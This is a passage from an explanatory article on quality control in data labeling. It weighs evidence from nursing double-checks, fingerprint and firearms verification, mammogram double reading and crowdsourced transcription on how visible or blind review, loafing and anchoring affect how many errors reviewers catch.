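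Unlike Ye's analyst, a real labeler can adjust their work to please a reviewer, as auditors do when they tailor workpapers to a superior's preferences. A bonus for labels that the reviewer leaves unchanged could therefore easily reward labelers for pleasing the reviewer.

The nearest field evidence for this theory is the Swiss loan officers' inflated ratings. The officers were probably exaggerating more than being careless, but their behavior shows that people who go first sometimes submit worse work because someone will review it.

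### Two people watching the same machine

The clearest evidence that people work less carefully comes from people who check the same work at the same time. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated control room for a chemical plant. Alongside two other tasks, they watched an automated system make 144 decisions and could check each one by opening two raw readings. Some worked alone, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same decisions and that only the pair's joint result would count.

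People working alone fully checked about 112 decisions on average, while people with a partner checked about 85, 25% fewer. The gap widened over the 48 minutes, as solo workers checked slightly more and partnered workers slightly less. Together, a pair checked 125 different decisions, 11% more than one person alone, for twice the labor. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18).

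The experiment was too small to rule out a real gain for pairs. The automated system also never made a mistake, so the researchers counted how often people checked it, not how many errors they caught.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), participants who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair's combined result was no better than one person's. Participants who expected individual feedback after the experiment did about as well as people working alone, so their pairs caught more failures than a single person did. The feedback would come too late to help them during the task, so expecting it was enough to improve their performance.

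The setup in both experiments is closer to two labelers working blind than to a labeler and a reviewer. They suggest that an owner who scores only the combined label may get much less than two people's worth of effort.

### One person after another

Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested a sequence closer to label review. Participants did a quality-control task in a simulated chemical plant while handling two other tasks. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) explains that the second person received the first person's ratings in the nonblinded experiment but not in the blinded one.

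Neither person reduced their effort with blinding. Without blinding, the first person still worked as hard, but the second did substantially fewer checks and caught fewer defects. The second person did not put the saved effort into the other tasks. Even so, pairs found more defects than people working alone in both experiments.

The second person in the nonblinded experiment had a highly reliable partner, so seeing accurate ratings may have mattered more than seeing ratings at all. An experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997), which Cymek also describes, supports this. People checking a document after a highly reliable reviewer spent less time and missed more errors, but people checking after a less reliable one did not.

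Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, tested whether people who check first put in less effort. Participants searched ultrasound images of a metal part for flaws. Those who believed that another inspector would repeat the task after them put in as much effort as those working alone. In a second experiment, Bertović told some of the people going second that their predecessor was highly experienced. This did not make them less careful, perhaps because, as Cymek notes, the predecessor had found only 66% of the flaws and they could see that there were more to find.

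Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks. Participants searched 320 images that looked like mammograms for the letter E, which was hidden in about one image in ten. The images were blurred until a participant moved the mouse over them, so the computer could record how much of each image people inspected and for how long. In the blinded experiment, the 60 participants showed no sign of working less carefully in either position.

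In the nonblinded experiment, which had 57 participants, those going second saw scripted marks that supposedly came from their partner. The marks were all correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then disappeared, which left nine letters for the second person to find without help.

| Position, nonblinded experiment | Seconds per image | Letters found, of the nine in the last quarter | False alarms, whole experiment |
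|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First of two | 8.9 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second of two | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.4 |

People going first spent significantly longer on each image than people going second. They also spent longer than people working alone, although this difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). Knowing that someone would see their marks may have made them more careful. People going second spent 8% less time than people working alone and had slightly fewer finds, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Cymek had planned for enough participants to detect large differences between groups, so the study could have missed a moderate drop in effort.

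People don't reliably report when they put in less effort. In the nonblinded experiment, all three groups gave an average rating of 5.9 out of 7 when asked whether they had put in maximum effort. Torka and colleagues found more generally that people working in teams reported it when they worked harder, but not when they worked less hard. Timing reviewers' work and planting errors for them to find is therefore better than asking them whether they are still careful.

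These were short sessions in a laboratory. Cymek paid each participant €20 for about an hour, so finishing an image sooner earned them nothing extra. A labeler paid by the item would have a stronger reason to rely on the reviewer.

### When being watched helps and when it backfires

Review can also make a labeler more careful. In a 1999 survey of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that only some kinds of accountability lead people to think harder. People need to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their judgment. People also shouldn't know the audience's opinion, because when they do, they tend to move towards it instead of examining the question.

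Control can also make workers contribute less. In an experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), each worker received 120 points and chose how many to give up, with the employer receiving two points for each. The employer could first impose a minimum. When employers imposed a minimum of 10 points, workers gave 17.5 on average, compared with 23 when there was no minimum. Falk and Kosfeld attribute the drop to workers feeling distrusted. A minimum of 20 raised the average because it was high enough to make up for the lost goodwill. In a later replication, the negative effect of control disappeared when the minimum applied to both sides.

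These results are compatible. Accountability helps when someone will check the quality of a person's work and the person accepts the check as reasonable. Control is more likely to backfire when the rule enforces a low standard, applies to only one side and suggests that the owner expects the worst.

Requiring labelers to keep every item open for at least two minutes resembles Falk and Kosfeld's minimum. The rule would stop the fastest clicking, but labelers could wait out the time without reading, and a conscientious labeler might resent it. Asking for a short reason on some items, and telling labelers in advance that a reviewer will read it, is closer to what Lerner and Tetlock recommend. Assigning reviewers at random also helps, because a labeler who doesn't know who the reviewer will be can't cater to that person's tastes.

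### How much slack would cancel the benefit?

The error formula from earlier also gives the point at which a labeler's slackening cancels the benefit of review. Let *p* be the labeler's error rate when working alone. Setting the error after review equal to *p* gives the error rate under review at which the owner would be no better off:

break-even error rate = (*p* − *f*) / (1 − *d* − *f*)

With *p* = 10%, *d* = 60% and *f* = 2%, the break-even error rate is 0.08 / 0.38, or about 21%. The labeler would have to make more than twice as many mistakes as before to cancel the benefit of review. If the labeler normally errs 5% of the time, the break-even rate is 7.9%. If the normal rate is 3%, the break-even rate is 2.6%, so review does harm even if the labeler is as careful as before.

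Suppose the labeler stops reading some items and picks one of two answers at random, getting half of those wrong. The 10% labeler would have to guess on about 28% of items to cancel the benefit of review, and the 5% labeler on only about 6%.

In the control room, each person with a partner checked 25% fewer decisions than someone working alone. The next table shows how a similar loss of effort would affect a dataset in which 10% of labels are wrong without review. If the labeler slackens, they guess on a quarter of the items, which doubles the error rate to 20%. If the reviewer slackens, they catch a quarter fewer errors, so *d* falls from 60% to 45%.

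| Who slackens | Wrong labels before review | Wrong labels after review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 5.8% |
| Reviewer only | 10% | 7.3% |
| Labeler only | 20% | 9.6% |
| Both | 20% | 12.6% |

Two people can therefore do worse than one, but with these numbers both would have to put in much less effort. None of the experiments above found pairs doing worse than one person. At worst, the pairs in the control room did no better than one person, and in the one-after-another experiments pairs did clearly better. Less effort from the person going first would do the most damage in this example, but the experiments found no such drop. The most realistic row for visible review is probably "Reviewer only", in which the owner loses about a third of the benefit.

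The table may also overstate the harm from a careless labeler, because random guesses produce many obvious mistakes that a reviewer would catch more than 60% of the time.

Adding people makes the problem worse. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, in which social loafing reduces each person's reliability by about 15% for every person added. In that calculation, crews of two or three still do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. Effort seems to fall in large groups. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, average individual effort in the largest groups was roughly 30% lower than among independent workers, measured by the actions people took and how long each kind of action usually lasted. A team worried about a weak reviewer would therefore do better to measure what share of errors that reviewer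 catches than to add a third and fourth approval.

### Records, names and feedback

The 2018 control-room result suggests an easy remedy, telling labelers and reviewers that they will each see their own results. For labelers, this means keeping the original label and recording whether it was right. If a reviewer corrects a label without recording the change, the labeler never learns of the mistake, and the owner has only the final data, which reveals little about the labeler's effort.

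Individual records need a fair number of items. The reviewer in the example above would change about 8 in 100 labels from a labeler who errs 10% of the time, and about 14 in 100 from one who errs 20% of the time. Chance could easily hide that difference in a sample of 100. Of 400 labels from each, the reviewer would change about 31 for the better labeler and 54 for the worse one, a difference that is much easier to detect. The owner should compare labelers on similar items, and an adjudicator should confirm each change before it counts against anyone, because some changes will be false corrections.

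Reviewers need their own records too, based on planted errors and on outside audits of the labels they approved. Planted errors may also help if reviewers slacken because the labeler seems never to be wrong, since regularly finding mistakes gives them a reason to keep looking. Each approval should have one named reviewer responsible for it, and so should each job that isn't tied to a particular item, such as fixing a contradictory guideline.

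Records that attribute each task to one annotator can be misleading when annotators help each other. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes annotation centers that judged progress by each annotator's own tasks, even though annotators constantly tilted their monitors towards their neighbors to ask for an opinion. In one project, three or four annotators worked together to verify the bill of an adult shopping with three children, all grabbing products from different aisles. Recording that label as one person's work would deny the others credit and leave one person to take the blame if it was wrong.

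A check may be less effective if the checkers talk to each other. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. A project could collect each person's answer before letting them discuss the difficult items, and attach the names of everyone who took part to the final label.

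## Does it matter whether the reviewer sees the first answer?

Reviewers who can see the first answer agree with it more often than reviewers who can't. Hiding it probably helps them catch more errors, but direct evidence is limited. A large study at an Australian children's hospital included almost no independent checks, and the only field study of blind review in firearms casework could measure how often examiners disagreed but not how often they were wrong.

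### What a visible answer does

Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their judgments towards a number or answer they have already seen. In an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the number was obviously irrelevant to the question. A colleague's label is much better evidence of the right answer than the wheel's number was, so a reviewer has more reason to shift towards it.

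Confirmation bias affects how people look for evidence. A reviewer who sees that the labeler chose answer B may read B for its strengths and A for its faults, and so find support for a choice that a fresh reader would have rejected.

A visible label also changes the reviewer's question from "what is right?" to "is this acceptable?" Suppose a safety policy rates requests from 1 to 5, and a labeler gives a 3 to a request that deserves a 4. A reviewer who hasn't seen the 3 would probably choose 4, but one who has seen it may think it defensible and approve it, even after reading the request carefully.

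Some deference to the first answer is sensible. Suppose labelers are right 90% of the time, and a reviewer's own reading of an item favors the other answer by 3 to 1. The labelers' accuracy puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favor of the label. Together, these make the label three times as likely to be right as wrong, so the reviewer should approve it. But the owner then never learns that the reviewer leaned the other way. If the reviewer had labeled the item without seeing the first answer, the two labels would have disagreed and the item would have gone to an adjudicator.

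### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In a 2021 study, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. Observers recorded what the nurses did, and a researcher who didn't know which doses had been double-checked compared these records with the patients' charts to find errors.

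Hospital policy required an independent check for about 70% of the doses, and nurses were not supposed to tell each other anything that might influence the result. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, reports that nurses checked only 1% of these doses independently. For 93%, they shared information during the check, for example by naming the drug. Researchers call a check with shared information a primed check. The remaining 6% or so had an incomplete check or none.

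The checks made no measurable difference to the error rate, which was 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 of the others. These rates are high because an error meant any departure, other than in timing, from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. According to Macquarie University's *Errors in administration of medicine*, most errors were minor, and 11% to 13% were potentially moderate to serious. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, that added up to 133 hours a day and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

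Nurses skipped or failed to complete the required check on only 231 of the 5,140 doses, so the comparison is weaker than the total might suggest. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the researchers estimated that double-checking cut the odds of an error by 11%. The plausible range ran from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

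Patient Safety Solutions' *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020) objects that few hospitals require so many double-checks, and that checks tend to become perfunctory when nearly everything is checked. A labeling project that reviews every item runs the same risk.

### Why did optional checks do better?

For lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check. They did so for 26% of these doses. Doses with a second check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the others, and their adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower.

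Independence can't explain this, because only 7 of the 416 optional checks were independent. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, so the colleague knows what to look for. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation.

It is also possible that the checks did nothing. Nurses were more likely to request one when they weren't multitasking, and a nurse with time to find a colleague also has time to measure a dose carefully. The researchers adjusted for multitasking and 12 other factors, but they couldn't adjust for how conscientious each nurse was. But if nurses sought help with doses that were unusually easy to get wrong, the checks may have prevented more errors than they appear to have. Only an experiment that assigns checks at random could separate these possibilities.

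Labeling projects could run that experiment with little extra work. Labelers would mark the items they were unsure about, and the project owner would send a random half of those items to a reviewer.

### What happens when nurses really check independently

Earlier research helps little with this question. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies and rated three as good. One of the three, from a Finnish hospital, linked double-checking to fewer errors. Another found no significant effect, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the rules.

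The study with no significant effect was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, and its results still favored double-checking. Nurses noticed a wrong dose in 33% of double-checks and 9% of single checks, and they noticed a wrong drug in 100% of double-checks and 54% of single checks. With so few pairs, the difference for the wrong dose could have been due to chance. The researchers also used insulin for the double-checks and a sedative for the single checks, so nurses may have noticed more errors because they were warier of insulin. Koyama and colleagues note that only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones.

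A randomized trial has since tested independent checks. In *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, Westbrook, McMullan and colleagues (2026) ran 41 two-hour simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. Each pair of nurses used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order, with errors planted among the medicines.

| Share of planted errors found | One nurse checking | Two nurses checking independently |
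|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

Pairs did find more errors overall, but the gain was only about half what it would have been if the two nurses had missed errors independently. If each nurse missed 33.7% of errors, both would then miss 0.337² = 11.4%, and the pair would find 88.6%. Shared blind spots probably explain part of the shortfall. Loafing may explain some of it too, since less experienced nurses found slightly fewer errors when they went first in a pair than when they worked alone, though this difference could be due to chance. People who went first in the laboratory experiments described earlier showed no such drop.

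The trial compared two independent nurses with one nurse. It did not include primed pairs, so it can't show how much of the gain came from independence and how much from having a second person. Independent checks took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and the nurses said they weren't feasible on a busy ward.

Westbrook now argues that hospitals should stop requiring double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites a 2024 study of an American children's intensive care unit that removed the requirement for high-risk medicines and saw no increase in errors among 4,417 patients over 40 months. If most of the checks there were primed, as in Sydney, removing the requirement may have taken away little protection against errors.

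Reviewers can look directly at a mistake and still miss it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were still correctable when the double-check took place, and all of them reached the patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses had discussed the step that was wrong.

### The fingerprint on the bag

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. The FBI searched its database and matched the print to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner verified the match, and the head of the unit agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in jail. The FBI withdrew the identification after the Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

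The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General later examined what went wrong. The first examiner had marked 15 features that the print on the bag supposedly shared with Mayfield's. Five of them didn't exist on the finger that had left the print. The investigators concluded that the FBI had read these features into blurry areas after seeing Mayfield's clear print.

Whether verification failed for the same reason is less clear. A panel of outside experts thought that knowing the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. The head of the unit admitted that his respect for his two colleagues had biased him, but he was not acting as a formal verifier. The formal verifier refused to be interviewed and had left no written reasons. The Inspector General found no sign that the verifier had rushed, and too little evidence to conclude that the verification procedure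 had caused the mistake.

The investigators gave weight to the fact that a court-appointed expert from outside the FBI also confirmed the match. He had no colleagues there to offend, but he knew the FBI's conclusion, and he later described his mind shifting "toward agreement with the Bureau's identification." The two men's prints were also unusually similar, with as many as ten features in similar positions, so even an examiner who didn't know the FBI's conclusion might have made the same mistake.

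FBI examiners told the investigators that verifiers almost never declined to confirm a match. The head of the unit had not had to settle one such dispute in thousands of identifications since 2001. As with a low share of changed labels, this could mean that the first examiners were excellent or that the verifiers caught very few errors.

### How many errors would a blind examiner catch?

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of fingerprints each. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers (0.1%). They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger.

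No two examiners made the same false match, which suggests that a blind second examiner would have caught all six. But six errors is a small sample, and the Mayfield case shows that several people can make the same error.

Examiners repeated each other's more common mistake, ruling out a true match, more often than chance would predict. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that a blind second examiner would have contradicted 81% of these errors and repeated the other 19%. If the errors were independent, the second examiner would have repeated only about 9%, the overall rate of this error in that group. By the formula used earlier for two blind labels, this implies a correlation of about 0.11 between examiners' errors. That is within the range of 0.08 to 0.16 that Kohli's estimates imply for people judging sentences, though the tasks are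 very different.

When the same examiners saw the prints again months later, they didn't repeat 70% of these errors. A project with only one expert could therefore catch many mistakes by having that person relabel some items after a long gap, without seeing the original labels.

The researchers in these experiments compared separate judgments to work out what a blind check would have found, rather than having examiners verify a colleague's work. In a real laboratory, hiding the first conclusion may not be enough. If verifiers receive only matches, they know what the first examiner decided, so Ulery and colleagues recommend sending them a mixture of conclusions. Similarly, if a safety project sends only "unsafe" labels for a second opinion, reviewers can tell what the first answer was even if the screen doesn't show it.

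### Five times the odds of disagreement

The most direct comparison of blind and visible review comes from a European firearms laboratory, where examiners compare marks on bullets and cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* found that the odds of two examiners disagreeing about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher when the second didn't know the first one's conclusion.

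Higher disagreement under blind review doesn't by itself prove that visible review is biased. In the earlier example with a 10% error rate, two blind labelers disagreed on 18% of items, while a visible reviewer who caught 60% of errors changed 7.8% of labels. The odds of disagreement are 2.6 times higher with blind labels, partly because the second labeler makes new mistakes. The firearms effect was larger. It was also stronger when the first examiner had the higher professional status, which is hard to explain without some deference.

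Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, conclude that laboratories should abandon visible verification because it reinforces errors and gives a false impression of independent support. That impression is a problem because a court or a data owner may count two signatures as two opinions. But the firearms study used real cases in which nobody knew the right answer, so it didn't measure whether blind examiners were more accurate, as Scurich and Albright acknowledge.

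### Two readers and an arbitrator

Breast cancer screening gives better evidence that a second judgment can improve results, because later tests show who has cancer. In a 2018 analysis of about 805,000 women screened in England, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied centers where two people read each mammogram and arbitration settled their disagreements.

The first reader alone would have recalled 4.8% of the women for further tests. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.2%, but arbitration brought it down to 4.1%. The second reader was the only one to flag 627 of the 7,055 cancers found, or about 9%. The system therefore found more cancers than the first reader alone would have, and recalled fewer women. The net gain is probably a little below 9%, because arbitrators may have dismissed some cancers that the first reader had flagged correctly.

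English centers differed in whether the second reader could see the first reader's decision. These figures therefore support adding a second judgment with arbitration, but they can't isolate the effect of hiding the first one. This arrangement is very similar to having two labels and an adjudicator, and it likewise reduces false alarms as well as misses.

### When showing the label is the better choice

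Visible review is usually quicker, which matters when experts are scarce. Suppose an expert has 100 hours and can either label an item blind in 12 minutes or check a visible label in 4. The expert could cover 500 items blind or 1,500 with the labels showing. The table assumes that 10% of the labels are wrong and uses detection rates from the earlier examples. It leaves out the adjudicator's time, and this omission favors the blind method.

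| | Items covered | Errors fixed | Right labels spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind second label and adjudicator | 500 | 43 | 2 | 41 |
| Visible review, 60% detection rate | 1,500 | 90 | 27 | 63 |
| Visible review, 35% detection rate | 1,500 | 53 | 27 | 26 |

Visible review is the better choice here if its detection rate stays above about 45%. A project owner who suspects strong anchoring should measure that rate before choosing. If the project has only 500 items, the extra coverage has no benefit, and blind review produces cleaner data.

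Visible review also has an advantage on long tasks. Suppose a labeler spends two hours comparing two 30-page research reports and notes that one misquotes a key source on page 22. A reviewer who sees the note can check the quotation in a few minutes. A blind second labeler might never notice the error, and the adjudicator would then have to choose between a well-founded label and an uninformed one. Visible review helps with long mathematical proofs for the same reason, since the reviewer needs to check the labeler's reasoning as well as the verdict.

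The labeler's notes can also mislead the reviewer. A note about page 22, for example, can draw attention away from a worse mistake on page 9. Showing the reviewer the first answer is safest when the note points to something the reviewer can check independently, as the mortgage bank's risk managers could check an applicant's income.

### Judge first, then reveal

As a compromise, the reviewer can record a judgment before seeing the labeler's answer. The software saves this judgment, then shows the first label and any reasons, and lets the reviewer reconsider. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices similarly advises hospitals to have two professionals assess a medicine separately and compare their conclusions only when both have finished. After the Mayfield case, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that examiners document the features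 of a crime-scene print before comparing it with a suspect's.

Once the reviewer sees the first answer, the error rate depends heavily on how they resolve disagreements. In the earlier example, two people who each independently got 10% of labels wrong were both wrong on 1% of items and disagreed on 18%, with each right in half of the disagreements. A reviewer who always keeps their own answer therefore leaves 10% of labels wrong, as does one who always accepts the first answer. If the reviewer picks the right answer in 80% of disagreements, the error rate falls to 1% + 0.2 × 18% = 4.6%. The separate adjudicator in that example, who had no earlier answer to defend, left only 1.9% wrong.

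Having reviewers judge an item before they see its label takes about as long as labeling it blind, so a dataset owner may want to do this only on a sample. Hiding the label on a random share of items also directly measures how much seeing it anchors reviewers. For example, if reviewers caught 75% of 200 planted errors with the label hidden and 60% of another 200 with it visible, the estimated effect would be 15 percentage points, give or take 9.

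### Cheaper safeguards

Hiding the labeler's name and rank takes almost no effort. It should reduce the deference found in the firearms study and in the simulation with 43 pairs, where an older, more experienced colleague sometimes talked a nurse out of a justified doubt. The reviewer still sees the label, so they can still anchor on it.

Besides asking labelers for reasons, owners can require reviewers to write a reason before approving a label, such as the policy rule that a request breaks. This makes it harder to approve an item without reading it and leaves a record for later audits, which the Mayfield verifier did not leave.

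Written reasons can become rationalizations, though. The FBI examiners had a plausible explanation for each difference between the two prints, but together the explanations required too many coincidences. Asking reviewers for the best argument against the label, and for every doubt they explained away, would make it easier to notice when a label depends on too many such explanations.

Reviewers also need to expect that some labels are wrong. The FBI laboratory planned to mix non-matching decoy pairs into its blind verifications. Planted errors can create the same expectation in a labeling queue, provided that rejecting a label takes no more effort than approving it. At the FBI, every disagreement had to go to a supervisor, who might have to decide that one of the examiners had made a mistake. The Inspector General warned that this gave verifiers another reason to agree.

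## What have direct tests of review in data labeling found?

In a field experiment on historical records, having one volunteer review another's transcription took less time than having two people transcribe the same records independently, but was less accurate for some kinds of information. In a later test on handwritten letters, volunteers who could see earlier transcriptions got more done than those who couldn't, and their transcriptions were closer to an expert's. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second project used software instead of a person to settle disagreements.

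### Two transcribers or one reviewer

FamilySearch, a genealogy organization, asked volunteers to copy names, dates and places from photographed records into a searchable index. Two volunteers indexed each batch separately, and an arbitrator settled their differences. *Quality control mechanisms for crowdsourcing* (Hansen, Schone and colleagues, 2013) compared this method with peer review, in which one volunteer checked another's entries. Peer review was significantly more efficient, but arbitration was more accurate for some fields.

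Anchoring may explain why peer review was less accurate for those fields, since a reviewer who already sees "Martin" on the screen may not notice that the faded handwriting says "Marten". If anchoring is the cause, a project could use different checks for different parts of the same item. For a safety label, a reviewer could check the request's topic with the first labeler's answer showing, while a second labeler rates the request's severity without seeing the first rating.

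FamilySearch later moved to a form of peer review. In 2021, a volunteer posting in the user forum thread *where do i find accuracy of indexing projects* called the two indexers and an arbitrator "the old system". The blog LDS365 describes the newer system, in which a second person had to review every batch before publication. Volunteers could become reviewers after indexing 1,000 records. This check took less work than the old one but still became a bottleneck, and at one point more than 7.7 million records were waiting for review. By April 2025, new technology had replaced the whole indexing program.

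A labeling project can run into the same problem. If a labeler finishes 30 items an hour and a reviewer can check 90, the project needs one reviewer for every three labelers. With one for every six, half of each day's labels will still be waiting for review at the end of the day, and the project manager will be tempted to approve them unread.

### When seeing earlier answers helped

*Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, by Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues, reports a 2018 test by Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help with research. The test divided volunteers between two versions of a project to transcribe letters by American anti-slavery campaigners. In one version, volunteers transcribed each line without seeing anyone else's attempt. In the other, they could open earlier transcriptions and submit one unchanged, edit it or write their own. In both,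 software combined the attempts by taking the most common word in each position, and a line was finished when an average of three people agreed on each word.

| | Independent | Earlier attempts visible |
|---|---|---|
| Registered volunteers | 1,598 | 1,543 |
| Lines transcribed | 186,789 | 245,038 |
| Test pages closer to the expert's text | 4 of 19 | 14 of 19 |

The two versions tied on the remaining page. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant, though the 19 pages came from only five letters.

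Volunteers who saw earlier attempts submitted 31% more lines than those who worked independently, mostly because they spent more time on the site. Multiplying the number of sessions by their average length gives about 3,500 hours for the volunteers who saw earlier attempts and 2,900 for the independent group. Those who saw earlier attempts submitted about 70 lines an hour, compared with 64, so they were only 9% faster. Keeping volunteers interested is a benefit, but a company that pays labelers by the hour would gain much less.

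The software accounts for some of the difference in accuracy because it sometimes merged neighboring lines into nonsense, especially where the writing was small. People working alone also tended to skip the hardest lines, which then never reached agreement. These problems don't fully explain the gap, which remained when Blickhan and colleagues removed the three worst pages, though smaller merging errors could still have affected the other pages.

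Merging labels is trivial when each one is a choice between two answers, so this result is only weak evidence against blind labels for preference data. It is more relevant when labelers write long text, such as an example answer for an AI system to imitate. A second writer could improve the first one's draft, so nobody would have to combine two versions.

Agreement is also weaker evidence of accuracy when people can see earlier attempts. Volunteers who opened the list of earlier transcriptions submitted one unchanged 81% of the time. Some of them had presumably checked it carefully, but three matching transcriptions could also mean that one person transcribed the text and two others accepted the result.

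### Separating finding from fixing

In 2010, Bernstein and colleagues proposed another division of labor for Soylent, a word processor that sends editing work to people online. In their Find-Fix-Verify method, one group marks passages that need work, a second suggests changes, and a third votes on the suggestions. If this method were applied to labeling, one person would flag a doubtful label, another would relabel the item, and a third would choose between the two labels.

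The third step works like the repair described earlier, in which someone checks only the reviewer's proposed changes. In the project with a 10% error rate, a third person who correctly judged 95% of the changes would cut the wrong labels left after review from 580 to 439. That removes one error for every 5.5 extra judgments, compared with one for every 24 in the original review. But the third person can't fix the 400 errors that the reviewer never flagged.

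### Choosing what to review

The most detailed evidence on a working system comes from *Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015), which describes a company that turned restaurant menus and other price lists into structured data. Entry-level workers corrected the output of software, sometimes for hours, and more trusted workers then reviewed some of the results. The best reviewers also reviewed other reviewers. The company paid reviewers by the hour and entry-level workers a fixed price for each task.

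Two of the researchers compared versions of each task from before and after its first review, without knowing which was which. They looked only at tasks in which the reviewer had changed more than 5% of the text. Of 71 usable tasks, review improved 51, made no noticeable difference to 13 and made 7 worse. With so few tasks, the true share that got worse could plausibly be from 5% to 19%.

Improvements therefore outnumbered harmful changes by about seven to one. This is good evidence that large corrections were worth making, but it doesn't give a detection rate, because the researchers didn't look for errors that reviewers had missed. The ratio also excludes tasks with small changes, where there was less to gain.

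Haas and colleagues also built a model, TaskGrader, to predict which tasks contained the most errors. It used information such as the time the worker took, the number of remaining spelling mistakes and the worker's record on earlier tasks. The system could send a task for a second review if it was likely to contain many errors, and skip review if it was likely to contain few. The table expresses their published gains over random selection as a share of the errors that reviewing every task once would catch.

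| Reviews per 100 tasks | Random selection | TaskGrader, best mix of first and second reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 44% |
| 40 | 40% | 61% |
| 60 | 60% | 81% |
| 80 | 80% | 97% |
| 100 | 100% | 116% |

With 80 reviews per 100 tasks, the company could have caught nearly as many errors as it would by reviewing every task once. Targeting reviews had the greatest advantage over random selection when reviews were scarce. Errors were concentrated in a minority of tasks, which makes targeting easier. In 62% of tasks, reviewers had changed less than 2.5% of the lines.

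In these figures, every changed line counts as an error, so an unnecessary rewrite counts as a successful correction. At first, the figures also included reviewers' rewording of comments that weren't part of the menu. The researchers calculated the gains from past reviews rather than by randomly assigning live tasks to the two methods. A labeling project could still copy the approach, but it should have an adjudicator confirm a sample of the changes before counting them as errors.

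Second reviewers seem to have found different problems than first reviewers did. Among 39,180 tasks reviewed twice, the 20% that first reviewers changed most shared about 25% of its tasks with the 20% that second reviewers changed most. Chance would produce a 20% overlap. Haas and colleagues suggest that first reviewers may have missed errors when their attention lapsed, but two reviewers with different tastes could produce the same pattern.

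A project that reviews only suspicious items will gradually become less able to detect errors in the rest. Argonaut therefore also reviewed some tasks chosen at random, for example 5% of all tasks in addition to the 25% that looked worst. The company used only the random reviews to retrain the model.

### Screening labelers instead of labels

In Argonaut, facts about the task predicted errors better than the worker's record did, perhaps because the company had already reduced the hours of its weakest workers. A more recent proposal, by Cai and Li, relies entirely on the labeler's record. The labels come from ordinary chatbot users, who choose between two answers to their own questions. Cai and Li argue that there are too many labels for experts to check each one, and that the company can't plant questions with known answers because users decide what to ask.

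Their solution is to generate the two answers with different models, one stronger than the other. Suppose attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer 70% of the time. Someone who clicks at random will choose it 50% of the time. After 100 choices, the margin of error on one user's rate is about 10 percentage points, so the two kinds of user are fairly easy to tell apart. After 20 choices, it is about 22 points, which is wider than the 20-point gap between the two rates.

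Cai and Li trained better models when they first filtered out inattentive users. But the method can't identify which of a careful user's labels are wrong. It can also misclassify users with unusual tastes or questions as careless, because its simplest version assumes that the stronger model is equally likely to win for every user. The method replaces review where review is impractical, so the results don't show whether a reviewer would do better.

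### What dataset papers usually report

Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported that people had labeled or validated the data. They judged quality management to be good or excellent in most of the papers they assessed, but subpar in 30%. These ratings partly reflect how well the researchers described their work, because a team that checked its labels carefully but didn't mention it would look the same as one that never checked.

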